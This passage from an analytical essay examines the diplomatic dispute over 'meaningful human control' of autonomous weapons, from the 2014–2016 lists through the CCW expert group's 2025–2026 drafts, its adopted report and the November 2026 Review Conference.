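A dispute can also have several causes, as the operator's case does. Chalmers calls a dispute partly verbal when it arises only partly from a difference over meaning. The order of the steps then matters, because two governments that fix the number first may agree on thirty seconds while one means the pilot and the other means the staff officer. Chalmers calls this verbal agreement. A procedure that starts from disputes will miss it, so negotiators should also try removing the phrase from sentences that everybody accepts.

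Finally, Chalmers allows that some concepts may be so basic that we cannot state a real dispute about them once we forbid the words for them. He thinks such cases are rare, and he treats the method as an aid to judgment, not a mechanical test. But one could arise here. Suppose a delegate says that a human being should decide whether another dies, and the chair asks her to explain this without "human", "decide" or "should". She may have nothing to add, but that wouldn't show that she doesn't know what she wants.

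## What happened when states and scholars spelled the phrase out, 2013 to 2026

Since 2013 campaigners, scholars and diplomats have repeatedly listed what meaningful human control requires. Governments have never banned the phrase from their own talks to find out what they disagree about, but each list is a rough experiment. We should expect different results from spelling the phrase out depending on whether it is vague, ambiguous, open-textured or essentially contested.

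Suppose a drafter explains the phrase by writing, "A trained operator must be able to stop the weapon in time." If the phrase was ambiguous, the argument should end or shrink, because everyone now knows she means an operator with the power to stop the weapon. If it was vague, delegates should go on arguing about how much time is enough, but they should be able to compromise on a figure. If it was open-textured, delegates should be able to apply the sentence to every weapon they know, and new arguments should begin only when an engineer builds something they didn't foresee.

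If the parties disagree about what human control is for, we would expect them to argue over "trained", "able" and "in time" in the new sentence, with the same people taking the same sides as before for the same reasons. If governments are mostly bargaining, we would expect their positions to follow their interests however the sentence is worded.

Contestedness and bargaining are hard to tell apart, since we would expect people to stay on the same sides in either case. But someone with a conviction about control should apply it consistently to every wording. A bargainer can accept a word he used to reject once it no longer restricts his weapons, and can object to a sentence he had no problem with before.

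### Three lists from 2014 to 2016

Article 36 first sketched the requirements in 2013. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars who oppose autonomous weapons, brought a stricter list to the CCW in 2014. The Center for a New American Security published its own list in 2015, and Moyes wrote a new one for Article 36 in 2016.

| | Robot Arms Control committee, 2014 | Center for a New American Security, 2015 | Article 36, 2016 |
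|---|---|---|---|
| What the person must know | everything relevant about the target area, including changes since the planning | enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful | accurate information about the aim, the technology and the context |
| What the person must do | take an active part, with time to think about the target | make an informed, conscious decision to use the weapon | judge and act in time |
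| Power to stop | a means of quickly suspending or aborting the attack | not on the list | a potential for timely intervention |
| The weapon | not on the list | designers and testers make sure that trained operators can control it | predictable, reliable and transparent |
| Answering for the result | not on the list | not on the list | accountability to a certain standard |

All three lists concern the people who use the weapon, so Crootof's State Z, which thinks good programming is enough, would fail all of them. To that extent the lists removed the ambiguity, and the remaining differences are in plain words that all the authors could understand.

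They still disagreed. The think tank had brought up the catapult in reply to the committee. A catapult's crew cannot see who is behind the wall and cannot call back the stone, so by the committee's conditions soldiers have been attacking without meaningful human control for more than two thousand years. The reply is strong if ordinary military practice sets the standard, but the committee could answer that the practice was never good enough. Roff and Moyes wrote that states still had to negotiate, among other things, how far present practice should set the standard.

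The dispute is over which questions the operator must answer, though it looks like vagueness at first because "full" and "sufficient" seem to be amounts of the same thing. The think tank's operator has enough information when she can tell that the attack is lawful. The committee also wants her to consider whether the attack is necessary and appropriate, and she might decide that a lawful one isn't. More information about whether the attack is lawful doesn't settle whether it is necessary and appropriate, so a compromise such as "nearly full awareness" would satisfy neither side.

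Crootof predicted in 2016 that if states adopted the think tank's components, they would then argue over what counts as "sufficient information" and "proper training". Such an argument could arise from either vagueness or contestedness, so the forecast is not evidence for one over the other.

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, added another list of practical elements of human control, grouped into limits on the weapon, limits on the environment in which it operates, and ways for people to interact with it. In August 2024 the UN Secretary-General published a report summarising the views of 73 states and 33 civil society organisations (Klare and Liang, 2024, *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*). The word "control" was still in dispute after ten years of lists, and the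 United States warned in its submission that focusing on it would obscure the problem.

### A compromise wording

In 2023 the CCW parties instructed the GGE to formulate by consensus a set of elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text" that he revised after each round of talks. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* summarises a version from November 2024 in which "human control and judgement" were essential. Later versions used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

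The new wording combined terms from both sides. "Appropriate" and "judgement" had been in the American directive since 2012, and "control" came from Article 36. The combination should have satisfied both sides if they had objected only to each other's words.

The United States objected to it in 2025. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, its delegation said that the term was new, that the law of war did not require it, and that states interpreted such terms differently. The delegation opposed combining them "in a single package", arguing that a single standard would leave more room for different interpretations. It wanted the Group to set out existing legal requirements in detail, with specific measures to implement them.

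This is a diagnosis of ambiguity, and the suggested remedy resembles Chalmers's method of elimination. The Group tried something close to it. In September 2025, according to *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) in the South Korean magazine 한겨레21 (Hankyoreh 21), Pakistan explained "judgement" and "control" separately. Judgement meant answering questions such as whether a target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. Control meant being able to act on the answers by starting, stopping or changing an attack.

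The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, has both the label and a list of measures. Its central sentence calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", so that the weapons' use and effects comply with international law, "in particular IHL" (international humanitarian law, or the law of war). These are the words of the draft, not of the report that the Group adopted the following September. Under the draft, states should ensure such judgement and control through measures that include the following:

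- They keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethical considerations.
- The users can adequately anticipate and control the effects, for instance because they limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning in real time.
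- People can deactivate the weapon in a timely manner, "and/or" it has a mechanism that destroys or disables it.
- The users keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

The draft supplies many of the parts the phrase left out. With the rule about mission parameters, for example, the drafters anticipated the munition that changes its target model on the second day, though a delegate could still ask whether a target model is a mission parameter.

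The Harpy is harder to judge. Its commander would not need a way to call it off, because a self-destruct mechanism would be enough under the draft's "and/or". State Y would therefore not get the operator veto it wants. The commander would have to limit the area and the hours, but the draft contains no figures, and "adequately", "significantly" and "timely" are vague.

The draft also makes compliance with the law the purpose of human judgement and control. Responsibility appears in the chain of command and in a separate part on accountability, but the only support for the idea that a person should decide whether another dies is the phrase "ethical considerations". If a sentry drone obeyed the law better than its operators, a government could accept the central sentence in full and still argue that the drone needed very little human judgement at the time of the attack.

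At a consultation in January 2026, a few observers urged the Group to strengthen the wording and make clear that people must always retain judgement and control, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

### The last week of the Group's mandate

The Group's final session ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. By then the chair had suggested changing the requirement for the weapons from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". In the first phrase, "human" can describe both nouns or only "judgement". The new order removes this ambiguity because "human" describes only "judgment". Hankyoreh 21 described the choice between the two orders as one of the sharpest disputes of the meeting.

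An unofficial automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records the reasons. Israel welcomed the change, saying that treating "human judgment and control" as one concept "strongly invites" people to think of ongoing control over the weapon. It said that people might exercise judgment through system design, operational parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate. Portugal said that control must be inherently human, and the British delegate replied that human mechanisms were "only one facet" of the controls the law may require. Greece and Canada preferred the old order but could accept the new one, because the rest of the paragraph made clear that people exercise the control.

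Bangladesh worried about another part of the paragraph, which allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly". Its delegate did not want human involvement to become "merely remote or procedural" and said that judgment "must remain meaningful", using the adjective that the drafters had avoided.

The delegates were closer than the dispute suggests on whether people must control the weapon directly. Singapore objected that constant human control would contradict the idea of autonomy, and would be impossible for air defences that have seconds to react. The ICRC agreed that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but said it does require people to control the weapon's *effects* in a specific attack. It attributed similar points to Switzerland, Ireland and France. UNIDIR had asked in 2014 what the object of meaningful human control was, and by 2026 "effects"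 had become a common answer.

That is real progress on ambiguity, but the argument moved to the list of measures. The ICRC called the measures a minimum, all of them required, and pointed out that they set no thresholds for area or time. Canada did not believe that they were existing or cumulative obligations. Bangladesh complained that expressions such as "can limit" turned safeguards into options. With no thresholds to dispute, delegates disagreed about whether the text should mention the number of engagements at all. The record therefore shows little of the disagreement about amounts that vagueness would lead us to expect. Vagueness may never have been the main problem, or the Group may not have reached the question of amounts.

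On 3 September, according to the United Nations transcript, the chair told delegates that he was using "material" throughout because words such as "substantially" had "a certain level of unhelpful ambiguity". But "material" is also vague, with no sharper boundary than "substantially".

#### Four words with definitions

Earlier drafts had also required people to be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain what the weapons do. Hankyoreh 21 reports that Russia, India and Israel said on 2 September that terms such as "explainability" and "traceability" were unclear. The next day a representative of the University of Nottingham defined them, saying, for example, that traceability meant recording, preserving and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. The chair added his own clarification to the draft. Türkiye said that nobody could realistically demand absolute predictability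 from a learning system, and Pakistan replied that it wasn't asking for that.

If the objection had been that the words were unclear, two attempts to clarify them and Pakistan's concession should have weakened it, but the final report contains none of the four words. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the Group had less than two days left and the university was only an observer. Some governments may also have doubted that the definitions matched the law of war. Still, Crootof was right that the argument would move into the explanations, though the disputed words were "explainable" and "traceable" rather than "properly trained". The December draft's requirement that states train their personnel seems to have caused much less difficulty.

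The December draft prohibited anyone from using a weapon whose effects they could not anticipate and limit as the law requires. Israel now argued that the law requires a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm, but does not make foreseeing the weapon's own effects a condition of lawful use. The United States called the provision redundant. Austria found this hard to understand, since the provision had long been in the draft and no delegation had questioned it. According to the magazine, the final report omits the provision.

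Israel's argument may be sincere, but if it was an objection of legal principle, it is odd that nobody had raised it before. The December text included the warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", which gives every government a reason to save its objections for the last week. If governments were bargaining, we would expect late objections.

#### Who chose the targets

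The Group did better with its definition of the weapon. According to a United Nations transcript of the last day, the chair explained that the term "a specific group of targets" covers a grouping that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular enemy formation. If people specify only a class of targets and the weapon selects which objects within it to attack, the weapon counts as autonomous.

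This settles, for the purposes of the definition, a question that the swarm raised. If the commander picks out twenty launchers and the drones divide them among themselves, the drones would probably fall outside the definition, but drones that search fifty square kilometres for anything that fits a profile fall within it. So states can close a gap of this kind before it causes a dispute on the battlefield. Even here, one delegation objected to extra words about the moment of engagement, arguing in another United Nations transcript that it matters who determines the target, not precisely when.

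### A report adopted with different readings

The chair stopped the clock on the evening of Friday 4 September, and the Group adopted its report by consensus early the next morning. A week later, at a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he described the report's central requirement as control and human judgment that ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict".

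Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening the text. It says the references to design and development, ethical considerations, and predictability and the terms listed with it were removed. Removing "ethical considerations" left the list of measures without even a weak alternative to compliance as its purpose. Hankyoreh 21 reports that the limit on the number of engagements and the rule about mission parameters were also removed. The rule about mission parameters may have been removed very late, or kept in different wording, because Türkiye was still interpreting a paragraph on mission parameters hours before the text was adopted.

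The parties read the remaining text differently. On 1 September, in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Bonnie Docherty had asked states to link "human" to both "judgment" and "control". Human Rights Watch then summarised the adopted report as affirming that compliance requires "human control and judgment", which puts "human" back where she wanted it. It also reads the new formula about armed conflict as covering only the law of war. But Panama had argued during the session that other law, including human rights law, also applies in armed conflict, and on that view the formula excludes much less.

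Before the adoption, Türkiye stated its own reading of the text and asked that the meeting record include it. It understood that references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and do not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It took the word "must" in the text to reflect only obligations that each state already had.

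The first of these claims is less of a challenge than it seems, because the ICRC also says that control over effects follows from existing law and is not a new rule. The two disagree about what existing law demands. The ICRC thinks it requires users to control effects, with all the listed measures as a minimum. Türkiye accepted the text as a "technical reference" and opposed treating it as a step towards a binding instrument. Both can accept the same sentence because each thinks it adds nothing to the law, so their agreement on the wording does not resolve their disagreement about what the law demands.

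At the same preparatory meeting, Russia said that human control was important and that each state should decide its specific forms and methods. Austria wanted to avoid "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Both had just welcomed the consensus report, though Austria regretted the deletions. In the terms of the earlier discussion, the wording had moved from a placeholder that states expected to fill towards constructive ambiguity.

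### The consensus rule and the word "negotiate"

In November 2026 the CCW parties met for five days at their Seventh Review Conference. According to the Turkish outlet Anews, they agreed on a two-year mandate for the Group of Governmental Experts to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should be a binding protocol. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not ordered immediate negotiations on a binding treaty. Most countries wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relied on Swiss public radio and television. Some delegations refused the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop".

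The delegations refused "negotiate" because it pointed towards obligations, not because anyone was confused about its meaning. Much of the September quarrel was also about obligations. The chair removed a paragraph on manufacturing, stockpiling and transferring unlawful weapons because some delegations could not accept "shall", which suggested a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that already existed. Canada's dispute with the ICRC was partly of this kind, since both could read a list of measures the same way and differ only on whether states had to follow it. Counting all these as disputes over what human control means would make the phrase look far more troublesome than it is.

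Disagreement about a text's legal force can affect its wording, however. Portugal and France reminded the Group that it was not negotiating a treaty. That should have made precise wording easier to accept, but it didn't, because a government that expects the text to become the basis for a treaty has reason to fight now over words that might bind it later. From the amendments alone, an outsider cannot always tell whether a government rejected a measure for its content or for what might follow from accepting it.

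The consensus rule distorts the record too. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules, 70 of them among the 128 parties to the convention. Under majority voting, those 70 could have started negotiations, and the words "human judgment and control" might have stayed in that order. The text the Group adopted shows what the most reluctant governments would accept, and most of the others may have understood each other well enough to go much further. But the rule can also hide disagreement, because a government that accepts a paragraph on its own reading has no reason to ask whether others read it the same way, especially late on the last night.

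These effects work in opposite directions, and the texts alone do not show which is stronger. The evidence least affected by them is what delegates said when they had to give reasons. Israel explained why it wanted the new word order, and Portugal, Bangladesh and Panama explained what they feared from losing human control. Their reasons concerned what a person has to do and when, and would have divided the speakers whether or not the text was a treaty.

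### "Mindful" control and human "command"

Mexico's delegate was still asking for "meaningful human control" during the September session, according to a United Nations transcript. Two proposals from 2026 would replace one word of the phrase, and they are further tests of whether better wording helps.

Holland Michel's "mindful" fixes part of the meaning, because it requires attention, but it leaves open who must pay attention, to what, and when. The operator who has eight seconds to approve each target may concentrate fully throughout, and her army could call her mindful. A critic would reply that she is attending to a screen and not to the man on it. The commander of a Harpy could say that she was mindful when she drew the search area and studied who lived there, and a campaigner would answer that she should have been mindful when the weapon struck. The same people had the same disagreements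 over "meaningful". A government lawyer reviewing a new weapon would also find it hard to judge in advance how attentive its future users will be.

*Meaningful Human Command* proposes replacing "control", which it takes to mean direct oversight, with "command". By September 2026 Israel, Singapore, Türkiye and the ICRC had all denied that the law demands constant control over the weapon, so the change rules out a reading that few delegations were defending. The new term describes an arrangement familiar to armies, in which an officer sets the aims and is responsible for the result.

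The December draft already required a responsible chain of command, but the dispute over who or what exercises control continued. Someone who wants a person to decide on each death would find "command" worse than "control". The officer who activates the sentry drone commands it in every sense that matters to an army, even though nobody has considered the man in the pass. This critic would either reject the new word or, since the proposal keeps the adjective "meaningful", insist that command is meaningful only if a person considers each target.
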